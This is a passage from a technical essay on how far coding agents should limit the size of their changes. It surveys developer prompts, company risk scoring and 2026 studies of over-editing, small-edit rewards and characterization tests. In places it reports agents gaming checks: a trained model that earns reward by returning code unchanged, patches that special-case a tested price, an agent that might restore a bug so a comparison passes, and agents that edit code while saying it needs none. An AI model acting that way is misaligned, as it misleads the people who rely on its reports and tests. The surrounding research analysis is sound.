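A company could measure losses more reliably by choosing some unchecked patches at random, inspecting them thoroughly and updating the limit only after those inspections. It could also use a second version of the theory, which sets the limit from past cases with known outcomes. For 100 past tasks and a 5% target, the company would choose the largest limit at which no more than four tasks produced a faulty patch. That keeps the expected fault rate on the next task at or below 5% if the new task resembles the old ones and a higher limit never turns a faulty patch into a sound one. The second condition can fail, because a task that requires 100 lines may go wrong under a 50-line limit and succeed under a 150-line one. The company would also have to run the agent on each old task under several limits and check the results.

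### Rules that developers and companies use

Developers' instructions to their agents contain parts of this reasoning, but not the formula. Tech Dev Notes hosts a copy of the prompt that OpenAI's Codex command-line tool gives to GPT-5.1, an older model. The prompt requires changes to be "minimal and focused on the task". In existing projects, the agent must work with "surgical precision" and leave unrelated bugs alone, while in new projects it may be ambitious. It should still fix the root cause of a problem where possible, not just hide the symptom with a small patch.

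Under the prompt, an agent's freedom therefore depends on the age of the project, not on the quality of its tests. The prompt sets no maximum patch size. In the mode where it works without asking for approval, an agent that can't run tests must still do its "utmost best to complete the task". The prompt also prohibits adding tests to a project that has none, which rules out one way of raising *d*.

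OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, comes closer to the reversal term in the expected-loss rule. Under it, models should minimise side effects, especially irreversible ones, keep each action in proportion to its purpose, and prefer changes they can undo themselves to those the user would have to undo. Before an irreversible step, they may need to save a backup or do a dry run (a rehearsal without real effects). They must also stay within the scope agreed with the user, even when going further seems helpful. An agent fixing the invoice would have to ask before fixing the refund function if refunds were outside that scope.

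Anthropic's guide for Claude Code users says, "If you can't verify it, don't ship it." Taken literally, this rules out releasing any unchecked change, however small, but it doesn't stop the agent from drafting a large patch. The guide recommends a written plan for changes to several files, but not for a change the user could describe in one sentence. It encourages users to try risky changes and rewind if they fail, but warns that the tool's checkpoints miss changes made through shell commands.

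The published rule closest to a graded limit is in Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, a guide to organising software development around agents. As a company's safeguards mature, Claude can apply edits without asking about each one when the work is routine and has a tight specification, a small "blast radius" (the area a mistake could damage) and "code the tests already cover". The agent's freedom therefore depends on both how much a mistake could damage and whether tests cover the code, but the playbook doesn't specify how much coverage is enough. A code owner must still approve each merge. Anthropic warns that GitHub can count a bot's approval towards the required number, so companies should make sure that the code owners are people.

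Large companies also tie review to an estimate of risk. According to Clinton's *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, Claude writes about 80% of the code Anthropic merges. The company sorts its code into risk tiers and sets the amount of automated review for each tier. Some entire codebases require strict human approval. Elsewhere, people inspect a sample of the automated approvals, weighted towards riskier changes. Such a sample could supply the losses that a self-adjusting limit needs, but the company would have to correct for the weighting.

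According to Meta, its Diff Risk Score uses a language model trained on the company's past changes to predict how likely a new change is to cause a production incident. Meta used to stop nearly all changes to some code during sensitive periods, such as holiday shopping. It now uses the score to let safer changes through, and engineers made more than 10,000 of them during one event in 2024 with little effect on production. The size of a change may influence its score, but there is no fixed line limit.

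A score or a line limit is useful only if the changes it holds back cause more than their share of incidents. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk Using LLMs in Release Deployment* (2025) uses random selection as the baseline. If changes cause all the incidents, holding back a random 10% of changes would prevent 10% of the incidents on average.

Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues describe in *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* how Meta also uses the score to direct reviewers. The riskiest 5% of changes get a warning and an extra reviewer. The change's author can clear the warning by getting that reviewer's approval or by adding a way to switch the new code off safely. Anyone in a hurry can override it by giving a reason. The extra review raises *d* and the off switch makes the change easier to reverse, but neither requires a shorter patch.

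In a randomised trial on more than 15,000 risky changes, this process raised by 9.56% the share whose final version scored below the high-risk threshold, and increased reviewing time by only 0.45%. Reviewers also left more comments, and authors revised their changes more often. But the drop in risk is the model's own estimate, and an author could lower the score without removing a defect. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup, Suh and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar effort at Amazon Prime Video, where a faulty release could spoil a live broadcast that the company can't repeat.

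## Can agents be made to change less?

A limit on patch size would rarely block useful work if agents wrote only what each task requires. Developers have tried to reduce unnecessary edits by changing an agent's instructions or training, and some tools shorten the patch after the agent finishes.

### How much do models add to a one-line fix?

It is usually hard to tell how much of a patch is unnecessary, because nobody knows the smallest correct fix. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, avoided this problem by planting the bugs themselves. They took 400 short Python functions with tests and put one or two small errors into each, such as an off-by-one index. They kept a faulty function only if it failed the tests. Reversing the errors is a known minimal fix. In half the tasks, this means changing a single token (here, a name, number, operator or punctuation mark), and it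 never affects more than two lines.

For each repair that passed the tests, they calculated

excess = *E*(repair, faulty code) − *E*(minimal fix, faulty code),

where *E* is the edit distance between two versions, counted in tokens and divided by the length of the longer one. Suppose a function has 100 tokens and the minimal fix replaces one of them. A model makes that fix but also adds 60 tokens of input checks. Its edit distance is 61 / 160, or about 0.38, compared with 0.01 for the minimal fix, so the excess is about 0.37.

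In one task, correcting one line was enough to pass all five tests. GPT-5.4 passed the same tests, but it deleted five lines and added 60 that validated the inputs, converted data types, handled missing values and resampled a curve. Among the models that solved this task in all five attempts, the median number of added lines ranged from 2 to 60.

Some additions change what a program does. One function was supposed to write measurements of processor use to a file, one record per line. GPT-5.5 fixed the bug but also made the function write a single list at the end. The tests passed, although a program that reads the file line by line would probably fail.

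Excess edit distance is a fairly good measure of what developers care about. Three developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs. In 95% of the pairs where a majority had a preference, the majority found the repair with less excess easier to review. In a separate check of 100 repairs with high excess, 79 had unnecessary edits, 17 were valid alternative fixes, and four were unclear.

### Asking a model to preserve the code

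The ordinary prompt in this experiment ended with "Fix and complete my function", and a second version added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". Zhu and colleagues tested both in 50 settings, which included many of the leading models of early 2026 with and without extended reasoning. The table shows the averages and the results for five of the models in their reasoning modes.

| Model | Excess, ordinary prompt | Excess, added clause | Tasks passed, ordinary prompt | Tasks passed, added clause |
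|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.075 | 0.059 | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.145 | 0.077 | 85.8% | 87.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.265 | 0.218 | 76.3% | 77.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.299 | 0.159 | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.395 | 0.226 | 72.3% | 81.0% |
| Average of all 50 settings | 0.195 | 0.131 | 81.5% | 83.7% |

The clause reduced excess in every setting and raised the pass rate in 40 of them. The average gain of 2.3 percentage points is small but unlikely to be due to chance. The models answered in a single reply and could not run anything, so they were in much the same position as an agent without tests.

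Each model attempted the same tasks with both prompts, so task difficulty can't explain the gain. The result is some of the better evidence that unnecessary edits cause failures, and it is consistent with the link Tian and colleagues found between refactoring and compilation errors. But a model could also infer from the clause that most of the code is already right, which could help it find the bug whether or not it writes less. The word "complete" in the ordinary prompt may also have led models to add code, since the function wasn't missing anything.

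Zhu and colleagues also tried other wordings on one smaller model, Qwen3-14B, including a fixed line limit.

| Instruction | Excess | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.123 | 79.0% |
| Keep as much of the original code as possible | 0.074 | 80.3% |
| Find the bug, then fix it | 0.050 | 81.3% |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 0.035 | 80.8% |
| Change at most three lines | 0.024 | 79.3% |

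The three-line limit reduced excess the most, and the pass rate stayed about the same. But the limit never blocked necessary work, because no minimal fix changed more than two lines. The result supports a line limit for small repairs but doesn't show what a model would do under the same limit if the job needed 30 lines.

Neither more reasoning nor a larger model reliably reduced excess. In one family of models, average excess rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion, even though the larger models generally solved more tasks.

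### Training a preference for small edits

An instruction works only if somebody includes it, so Zhu and colleagues also tried to train a model to make small edits by default. They used four methods to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 4,141 programs with planted bugs.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce given answers, here the exact minimal fixes. A variant uses the model's own smallest working repairs instead. In preference training, the model learns to favour its smallest working repairs over its largest. In reinforcement learning, the model writes 16 repairs for each program, and training makes those with higher rewards more likely.

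The researchers tested each version on the kinds of bug used in training and on 20 other kinds. They also checked its general coding ability on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems on which the original model scored 32.6%.

| Training method | Passed, familiar bugs | Passed, new kinds of bug | Excess, new kinds of bug | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on minimal fixes | 93.2% | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
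| Fine-tuning on its own smallest repairs | 78.2% | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Preference training | 75.2% | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.2% | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

Supervised fine-tuning taught the model to reverse particular errors, and the model failed more than half the time when the errors were new. The tiny excess in that row counts only successful repairs. Reinforcement learning gave the best combination of small edits and correct repairs on new bugs, without reducing general coding ability.

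In reinforcement learning, a repair that passed the tests received a reward of 0.1 minus its excess, while one that failed received −0.2. The size term probably also improved correctness, since a version trained on correctness alone passed 73.5% of tasks with an excess of 0.189. But any working repair with an excess above 0.3 scores lower than one that fails, and a company might well disagree with that ranking. The repair with 60 tokens of input checks would score −0.27, so training would discourage it more strongly than a broken repair.

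The trained model also made smaller changes when given real bugs in another language, Java. On bugs confined to one method, it changed 35 tokens on average, down from 52, and solved 7.0% of the tasks, down from 7.4%. Because it solved so few tasks, these results are better evidence about the size of its changes than about their correctness.

### Multiplying size by success

In *CROCODIL*, Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) trained a model on changes to existing features as well as repairs. They wanted to know what happens when one model edits code written by another. Five models each wrote their own versions of functions from Rust projects, then applied the change from a real pull request to every version. In 14 of 16 comparisons, the four open models made smaller edits to their own code than to another model's, but only seven of the differences were statistically significant.

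To reduce these extra edits, Zhong and colleagues used a reward with two terms:

reward = size term × success term

size term = 1 / (1 + *α* × *D*(model) / *D*(developer))

success term = 0.2 × (1 if the code builds, otherwise 0) + 0.4 × (share of old tests that still pass) + 0.4 × (share of new tests that pass).

*D* is the number of changed characters plus one, multiplied by the number of changed lines plus one, and *α* is 0.33. Comparing the model's edit with the developer's allows more change on tasks that need it. If the developer changed 39 characters on one line, *D* for that edit is 40 × 2 = 80. A model edit of the same size gets a size term of 0.75, while one that changes 399 characters on 19 lines has a *D* of 8,000 and gets a size term of 0.03.

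Because the terms are multiplied, a tiny edit earns nothing if the code doesn't build. But a model can still earn a good reward by leaving the code unchanged. If the unchanged function builds and passes all the old tests but none of the new ones, its success term is 0.6 and its size term is almost 1. A fully correct edit earns less than that once its *D* is more than about twice the developer's.

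The researchers trained Olmo3 7B, the model that had made the largest edits, on 355 tasks. They compared the trained model with the untrained one, and with the untrained one given a strict prompt that listed things to leave alone, such as variable names and error handling. Relative size compares the edits that seven editors made on the same task, with 0 for the smallest and 1 for the largest.

| Model that wrote the function | Relative size: untrained | Relative size: strict prompt | Relative size: trained | Passed: untrained | Passed: strict prompt | Passed: trained |
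|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 16.9% | 12.3% | 19.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 16.2% | 16.5% | 18.4% |
| Olmo3.1 32B | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.24 | 20.0% | 21.3% | 25.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 12.4% | 19.3% | 20.9% |
| Olmo3 7B itself | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 24.1% | 12.7% | 20.3% |

Training more than halved the relative size of the edits and raised the pass rate on every model's code except Olmo3 7B's own. In one task, the model had to add a single case for a new type of processor. The untrained model also invented a list of processor types with invalid syntax, so the code didn't build. The trained model added only the case.

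The reduction was smaller on tasks that both versions solved. On Qwen3.5's functions, the average edit fell from 93 characters to 74, and on GPT-OSS's it fell from 157 to 106. On Olmo3.1's it rose slightly, from 94 to 96. Across all tasks on these functions, the reduction was between 41% and 51%. Much of the reduction therefore came from tasks that at least one version failed.

The trained model also returned 20% of the functions unchanged, possibly because doing nothing can earn a good reward. It sometimes left out necessary edits. For example, when one task required replacing an error type throughout a function, the untrained model did so, but the trained model kept the old type.

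### Does the habit carry over to code without tests?

Both training methods need tests to determine whether an edit works, so developers can't use either method directly on a project without tests. Once trained, though, the models can make small edits without tests. In both evaluations, they wrote their answers without running anything, and the researchers ran the tests only afterwards.

This suggests that the habit would continue in an untested project, but nobody has measured whether the edits there would be correct. Zhong and colleagues kept only functions that tests reached, and in the evaluation set those tests ran an average of 88% of the lines in the developers' versions. Untested code may differ in important ways, such as depending on other parts of the system that nobody has documented. Both research groups also worked with small models and single functions, and an agent that can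 search a whole project has many more places to make unnecessary edits.

If the tests used in training are weak, rewarding small working edits could teach agents a worse habit. Suppose the only test of the billing function checks the $19.99 item. The shortest patch that passes might handle that one price as a special case, and the reward would favour it over a proper fix. Rewarding small edits therefore requires tests strict enough to reject patches that are too small to fix the bug.

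### Why studies of prompting disagree

Zhu and colleagues found that one clause reliably reduced unnecessary edits, while Zhong and colleagues found that a strict prompt barely helped and sometimes made edits larger. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) compared 28 existing repair systems on SWE-bench Verified. On the tasks they solved, systems explicitly told to keep patches small made on average 209% more changes than the developers' own fixes, compared with 191% more for systems without that instruction.

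The comparison of 28 systems is weak evidence of what the instruction does. The systems also differed in their models, the amount of code they read and how often they revised a patch. Some teams may have added the instruction because their systems wrote long patches. Systems with only an implied preference for small patches made just 50% more changes than the developers, which would be strange if the wording were the cause. Luo and colleagues describe these findings as an association rather than causation.

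They also tested prompting in a controlled experiment and got a different result. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished patches from four of the systems and prompted it to make them more concise. On average, the original patches made 242% more changes than the developers' fixes, and the shortened ones made 18% more. But each system lost between 29 and 44 solved tasks.

| Comparison | What differed | Models | Tasks | Effect of asking for less |
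|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | One clause | Most leading models of early 2026 | One or two planted bugs in a short Python function | Excess fell by a third and slightly more tasks passed |
| Zhong and colleagues | A list of things to leave alone | Olmo3 7B | Changes from real Rust pull requests | Little or no reduction, with mixed effects on passing |
| Luo and colleagues, shortening finished patches | Whether a model rewrote the patch | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Real Python issues | Much shorter patches, but fewer solved tasks |
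| Luo and colleagues, existing systems | Almost everything | Many | Real Python issues | No reduction, but the cause is unclear |

The results of the controlled experiments are compatible. A capable model can follow a simple request to preserve code, especially when the correct fix is one or two lines and nearly every other edit is optional. Olmo3 7B is much weaker, and in the Rust tasks it also had to work out how much change each request required. Even a strong model has trouble with that decision, as the broken patches from Claude Sonnet 4.5 show. None of these experiments tests a current agent told to make small edits throughout a large task.

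### Shortening a patch after the agent finishes

Luo and colleagues developed RECAP, a tool that shortens an agent's finished patch without changing the agent itself. They trained a 27-billion-parameter model on long patches paired with shorter ones, including some patches that needed no shortening. With supervised fine-tuning alone, the tool cut too much, and the average number of solved tasks per system fell from 325 to 276. Adding preference training, which contrasted the model's own attempts with the developers' fixes, raised the average to 332.

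The resulting patches contained only 4% more changes than the developers' fixes. Some of the reductions were easy, because the agents' patches included leftover test files and scripts for reproducing the bug. But the tool also simplified code, for example by turning four nearly identical conditions into one loop.

Before shortening, the four systems had 1,300 correct patches between them. RECAP broke 93 of these and repaired 121 incorrect ones, changes that partly cancel out in the average. Somebody therefore needs to check the shortened patches too. A company with good tests could reject the broken versions. Without tests, it would be accepting a 7% chance of breaking a correct patch in exchange for a shorter one that might also fix an existing mistake.

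### Knowing when to leave code alone

Sometimes an agent should leave the code unchanged because somebody has already fixed the bug. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) gave agents 200 real bug reports for code that already contained the developers' fixes. Agents could add tests or comments, but any change to the working code counted as a failure. The five models made unnecessary changes in 35% to 65% of tasks.

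The researchers tried several instructions with two of the models.

| Instruction | Claude Sonnet 4.6: unnecessary changes | GPT-5.4 mini: unnecessary changes |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 43.5% | 63.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 34.5% | 52.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, but change nothing if it is gone | 19.5% | 11.5% |

Permission to leave the code unchanged seems to have mattered more than discovering that the bug was gone. When told only to reproduce and fix the bug, Claude acknowledged in 79.5% of attempts that somebody had already fixed it, but left the code alone in only 65.5%. With explicit permission to change nothing, it acknowledged the earlier fix in 81.0% of attempts and left the code alone in 80.5%. Giving this permission did not reduce success on ordinary bugs.

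Permission to change nothing did more harm when an earlier fix was wrong. The researchers took 150 bugs that a weaker model had tried and failed to fix, and gave the agents the faulty result. Given only the bug report, Claude wrongly left the code unchanged in 70.7% of cases and GPT-5.4 mini in 77.3%. With that permission, the shares rose to 81.3% and 93.6%. The agents solved at most 8.7% of these tasks with either instruction. An agent that prefers small changes could make the same mistake with its own work and stop after a partial fix.

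ETH SRI, the ETH Zurich research group behind the study, had found a similar pattern in an earlier test that included less popular projects. When GPT-5.4 mini was told it could change nothing, the share of already-fixed bugs for which it left the code alone rose from 24% to 77%. In one of the tests, another model, GLM-5, found that the reported bug was gone, then changed the code to fix a different bug that did not exist.

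Users can also push an agent into unnecessary changes. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user ask for more refactoring ten times in a row, without saying what to improve. Five models worked on 50 short programs and ten larger student projects, all already in good condition. The models made no changes in only 454 of 3,000 turns. Before a model first declined to edit a short program, the lines it had changed totaled, on average, between 8 and 31 times the program's original length.

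Automatic measures of code quality improved mostly after the first request and then levelled off, while dependencies between parts of the code kept increasing. On the short programs, Claude Opus 4.8 stopped making changes earliest, after about three turns on average. When the user kept asking, it started again and changed an amount of code nearly seven times the programs' original length.

The agents sometimes edited code while apparently saying that it needed no changes. On the student projects, 72% of the turns in which Opus 4.8 seemed to say this also contained edits. That figure may be too high, because a keyword search identified the statements and could have misclassified some replies. The test is also deliberately extreme, and an agent that refactors on request is at least doing what the user asked. Still, it shows that an agent that has decided to stop may edit again after another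 vague request.

### A second opinion can make a patch longer

Companies often use a second model to review an agent's work, and the reviewer can suggest unnecessary changes too. In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) paired a reviewer with a critic, a model that criticised its reviews. The coding agent, reviewer and critic all used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

One task was to add a header-row option to a table writer in Astropy, an astronomy library. Working alone, the agent wrote a 24-line patch that passed the hidden tests. With the reviewers, it wrote a 32-line patch that failed. During planning, the reviewer had asked what would happen if a user read a table separately. The critic did not object that this was outside the request, so the agent added a reading function and removed an existing setting.

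In another task, review made the patch shorter and better. In the plotting library Matplotlib, clearing a chart also erased its settings for hiding labels. The agent working alone wrote 45 lines to restore the settings afterwards, and the patch failed. With the reviewers, it changed the code that erased the settings, in a patch of about 20 lines that passed.

On all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the agent solved 71.6% alone and 75.2% with the reviewers, using about 4.5 times as many tokens with them. Review therefore seems useful overall. Qiu and Gill suggest adding a critic that checks whether each proposed change is within scope, which might have prevented the failure in Astropy.

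### Does any method respond to missing checks?

The instructions to preserve code that Zhu and colleagues tested are the same whether or not the code has tests. The rewards for small edits don't depend on the available checks either, so training encourages the same restraint everywhere. This may be enough for unnecessary edits, which are unwanted even in well-tested code, but it doesn't provide the limit the proposal calls for, which would get stricter as checks get weaker.

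Without such a rule, agents may do the opposite of what the proposal recommends. Gloaguen and colleagues also varied the information agents had when the bug was already gone. In each case, the prompt was just the bug report.

| What the agent had | Claude Sonnet 4.6: unnecessary changes | GPT-5.4 mini: unnecessary changes |
|---|---|---|
| Working environment, project history and a test for the bug | 27.3% | 30.0% |
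| Working environment and project history | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| No project history, and an environment the agent had to set up | 50.0% | 47.5% |

The agents changed code more often when they had fewer ways to check it. The researchers removed the history and the working environment together, so it's unclear which mattered more. The history was especially helpful because its latest entry contained the fix. The figures also measure whether an agent changed the code, not how many lines it changed. Still, they don't suggest that agents become more careful on their own when checks are missing. Allowing agents to leave the code unchanged lowered the rates of changing it in the hardest condition to 27.1% and 15.0%.

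Agents often write tests too late for the tests to influence how much code they change. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* traced the order of edits in 5,439 patches that included test changes. In 52.0% of them, the agent made all of its lasting test edits after the last code edit that the task needed. In only 16.7% did it make at least one lasting test edit before that code edit.

RECAP is a partial exception, because its procedure depends on whether tests are available. With tests, it shortens every patch and restores the original if the shorter version fails. Without them, a language model decides whether shortening is safe enough to try. The final patches had on average 19% more changes than the developers' fixes when tests were available and 10% more when they weren't. The patches were smaller without tests, as the proposal would recommend, but only because RECAP had no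 test failures that would make it restore the longer version. The procedure is meant to protect working patches from bad shortening, and it doesn't tell an agent to attempt less.

*Boundary contracts*, which set limits on an agent's maintenance work, might be another way to connect scope with checking. A pilot study, *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (2026), counts the expected edits an agent misses and the extra ones it makes. It accepts a patch only if all the required test evidence is present, but that evidence does not determine how large the patch may be.

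Developers could try to build a graded limit into the reward that Zhong and colleagues used, by raising *α* when the agent has weaker checks. They would still need tests to score each attempt during training, but could hide them from the agent on some tasks. There is little room to raise *α*, because doing nothing earns about 0.6 when the unchanged function builds and passes the old tests, while a correct edit of the developer's size earns 1 / (1 + *α*). Once *α* is above about 0.67, doing nothing earns more. Developers would need to reduce the reward for unfinished work first. Otherwise, they could train the agent to leave every bug in place when it has no tests.

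## When is it better to add a check than to shrink the change?

A company whose code has no tests can ask its agent to make smaller changes, or it can build a check first and then let the agent make the change the job needs. Building the check takes extra work, but small patches have faults too, and limiting their size doesn't reveal those faults.

### Small patches that leave work undone

A short patch may hide a symptom without fixing its cause. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) looked at 12 benchmark tasks that no agent had solved, even though the fixes were simple. The best agents found the right file in all 12. In 10 tasks, they failed because they patched the place where the fault appeared instead of its source, or misjudged how far the fix should reach.

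In one of these tasks, the plotting library Matplotlib doubled a figure's resolution on some Macs when a program saved the figure and loaded it again. The developers changed three lines in the code that saves figures, while an agent adjusted the display code in four files. Patching the symptom took more editing than fixing the cause, so this objection doesn't always count against small patches. But all 12 tasks had simple fixes, so they can't show how often fixing the cause takes more code than patching the symptom.

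Small patches can also be incomplete. *SWE-ABS* (2026) examined 100 patches that had passed a task's original tests but failed stricter ones. In 35% of them, the agent had fixed the main case and missed others. *OmniCode* (2026) gives the example of an agent that fixes a program's JSON output but leaves the same fault in its XML output.

The task requires both formats, but an agent under a size limit may stop after one. If it leaves out XML, a test of the XML output would show that the work is unfinished.

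*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a migration that an agent left half done. The agent had to make a scheduling library run under Python 3, which lacks some names that Python 2 provides. The developers' version defined the missing names once for the whole module, while the agent rewrote only the lines in one function that used them. Both versions passed the tests for that task and the next one. Later commits added code that relied on the module-wide names, and eight of ten tests on the third task failed with the agent's version because it had never defined them.

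The developers wrote that later code for their own version, so a team working from the agent's version might have noticed the gap sooner. A tool that lists undefined names would also have found the fault in the later code without running any tests.

### Do many small patches wear down a design?

A stronger objection is that each small patch may be harmless while 50 of them leave a program that nobody can safely change. Pan and colleagues tested a version of this claim with 100 sequences of three tasks, built from the histories of 50 Python projects. Agents did each task after the first twice, starting once from the developers' code and once from code they had changed themselves. Five agent systems with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, produced 1,996 pairs of attempts. In the table, success means passing the tests for the new task and all earlier ones.

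| State of the agent's own earlier code | Pairs | Success from the developers' code | Success from the agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

Part of the gap in the second row is automatic, because the agent also had to repair old faults that nobody had pointed out in order to succeed. But even on the new task alone, agents did 7.6 percentage points worse when their earlier code was broken. In one case, an agent wrote a function that split text into lines and lost the line endings. In the next task, it copied that logic into a second function, which failed for the same reason.

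When the earlier code passed its tests, agents did about as well building on their own code as on the developers'. The number of extra lines in an earlier patch had no clear link with later failure, though the analysis covered only 36 such failures. The harm came mainly from uncaught faults, which is a reason to keep and run the tests for earlier tasks, whatever size the patches are.

Three tasks may be too few for a design to decay, however, and the developers' median patch in these sequences was only 17 lines. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, followed agents for longer. Fifteen models each wrote programs from scratch and then extended them as the requirements grew, in three to eight steps. The researchers measured erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions:

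mass of a function = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions.

Complexity here is the number of independent routes through a function, which grows with each decision point in the code. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, and five that each have a complexity of 4 and 25 lines. The large function has a mass of 200 and the others have 20 each, for a total of 300, so erosion is 200 / 300, or 67%.

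Erosion rose in 77% of the runs. In one program, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight steps, partly because the agent wrote the same pair of branches for each of seven command-line options. Average erosion was 0.68 in the agents' programs and 0.34 in 473 open-source projects. The agents' programs also eroded about five times as fast per step as the open-source projects did per commit, but each step added a whole feature to a young program, while a commit to a mature project may change only a few lines.

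These agents had no limit on the size of their changes and could restructure their programs at every step, but the programs still decayed. Lifting a limit would therefore not be enough to protect a design. The study also can't show whether a limit would speed up the decay. Telling agents which bad habits to avoid lowered average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21 for GPT-5.5, but the share of steps on which its program passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. For most models, quality still declined from step to step.

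Asking for more restructuring may not help either. When Jiang and colleagues had a simulated user repeatedly request refactoring, most of the resulting edits were not structural refactoring, and the models added more code than they removed. On the student projects, GPT-5.5 split code into new functions more than 200 times as often as it merged functions. Some agents undid their own changes and then made them again.

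A team worried about the design of its code would therefore do better to make restructuring a separate job, with its own tests, than to let agents restructure whenever they fix a bug.

### Smaller repairs against checked repairs

*IaC-Guard-V* (Chauhan, 2026) measured the size and success of repairs to infrastructure files, which tell cloud services what servers, networks and permissions to set up. The scanner Checkov can search these files for security mistakes without running them. Chauhan had three models repair 50 files for the tool Terraform and 20 for Kubernetes, each with a known mistake, in three different ways.

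The plain prompt stated only that the file contained a security mistake. The structured prompt also named the broken rule and the affected part of the file, and required an answer in a fixed JSON format. The third method started with the structured prompt, ran the scanner on the result, and gave the model up to two more attempts with the scanner's findings. A repair counted as verified if the scanner could read the file, no longer reported the original mistake, and found no new kind of mistake.

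The table covers the Terraform files. Patch size is the median number of changed lines as a share of the original file's length.

| Model | Size: plain | Size: structured | Size: scanner loop | Verified: plain | Verified: structured | Verified: scanner loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.7% | 6.7% | 15.2% | 46% | 34% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.2% | 7.3% | 10.8% | 44% | 32% | 68% |
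| Llama 4 Maverick | 47.8% | 8.6% | 14.4% | 50% | 42% | 70% |

The structured prompt produced the smallest patches and the fewest verified repairs. Chauhan suggests that naming one part of the file made the models overlook the same mistake elsewhere in it. The loop's patches were at most about twice as large, and still smaller than the plain prompt's, so the check did not lead to sprawling changes. The paper's text says the loop's patches were larger than the plain prompt's for the Claude models, but its figures show the opposite.

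Most of the improvement came from a single round of feedback. Opus repaired 17 files on its first attempt, 28 more on its second and one on its third. In one file with an unencrypted disk, Sonnet switched off the server's public address instead of encrypting the disk. That patch changed one line and was valid code, so a size limit and a syntax check would both have accepted it. After the scanner reported that the disk was still unencrypted, Sonnet added the missing setting.

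This is weaker evidence against size limits than it looks. Nobody told the models to keep their patches small, so the short patches were a side effect of the format and the narrow instructions. The loop also had up to three attempts to pass the same scanner that then scored it. The scanner doesn't check whether the infrastructure still works, so a repair that encrypted the disk and removed the server's public address would count as verified even if customers needed that address.

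The result also depended on the kind of file. On the Kubernetes files, both Claude models repaired everything with every method, and the structured prompt raised Maverick's repair rate from 45% to 95%. These files usually describe one thing each, so a model that focused narrowly had little else to miss.

### Recording what old code does

Michael Feathers's book *Working Effectively with Legacy Code* (2004) recommends adding tests before making a large change to legacy code, which it defines as code without tests. The main difficulty is that programmers often have to change the code before they can test it. Feathers's answer is to make only the few careful edits that allow testing, then write characterization tests, which record what the code does now, and only then make the larger change.

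Suppose a company wants to restructure its billing module, and nobody has tested the tax function because it fetches each customer's record from a live database. The agent first edits three lines so that a test can supply a record directly. No test covers this edit, so a strict size limit makes sense here. Next, the agent runs the old function on last month's 2,000 orders and saves every amount. It can then make the 400-line change, run the new code on the same orders and compare the amounts. If a discount now comes off after tax instead of before, some of them will differ.

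The recording has to be thorough, because with one defect in every 500 changed lines, the 400-line patch stays within a 5% risk of a missed defect only if the checks catch about 94% of its defects. For example, last month's orders may not include a refund to a customer who has moved abroad, so the agent should also look for lines that never ran on the recorded orders and add cases for them.

The recording will also contain the bug, just as generated tests can. If the agent fixes the rounding while restructuring the code, the comparison will fail, and the agent may restore the truncation to make it pass.

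Separating the two changes reduces that danger. The agent first restructures the module, which should leave every amount the same. It then corrects the rounding and lists the amounts that changed. If prices are spread evenly, about half of them should rise by exactly one cent. Any other change on the list is a mistake, and a person can approve the new amounts as correct.

Even this procedure can miss the wrong tie rule. The correct tax on the $3.00 item is 23 cents, but the old code drops the half cent and charges 22, and Python's built-in rounding also gives 22. Because the amount doesn't change, the item never appears on the list. With a 7.5% tax, this happens for one price in 80. To find the error, somebody has to work out the expected tax from the rules without looking at either version of the code.

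### Tests written for one patch

Newer tools write tests for the lines a patch changes. *Change And Cover* (Zhou, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) presents one called ChaCo. It runs a project's tests, finds the new lines that none of them reach, and prompts a language model to write tests that do. It gives the model similar existing tests as examples, returns any error messages, and keeps only tests that pass and increase coverage.

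The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to generate tests for 145 pull requests from SciPy, Qiskit and pandas. About 27% of the tests passed, but those raised coverage of the new lines to 100% in about 30% of the pull requests, at an average cost of $0.11 per pull request. The researchers also submitted 12 tests to the projects. Maintainers merged eight, rejected two as not valuable enough, and had not decided on the other two.

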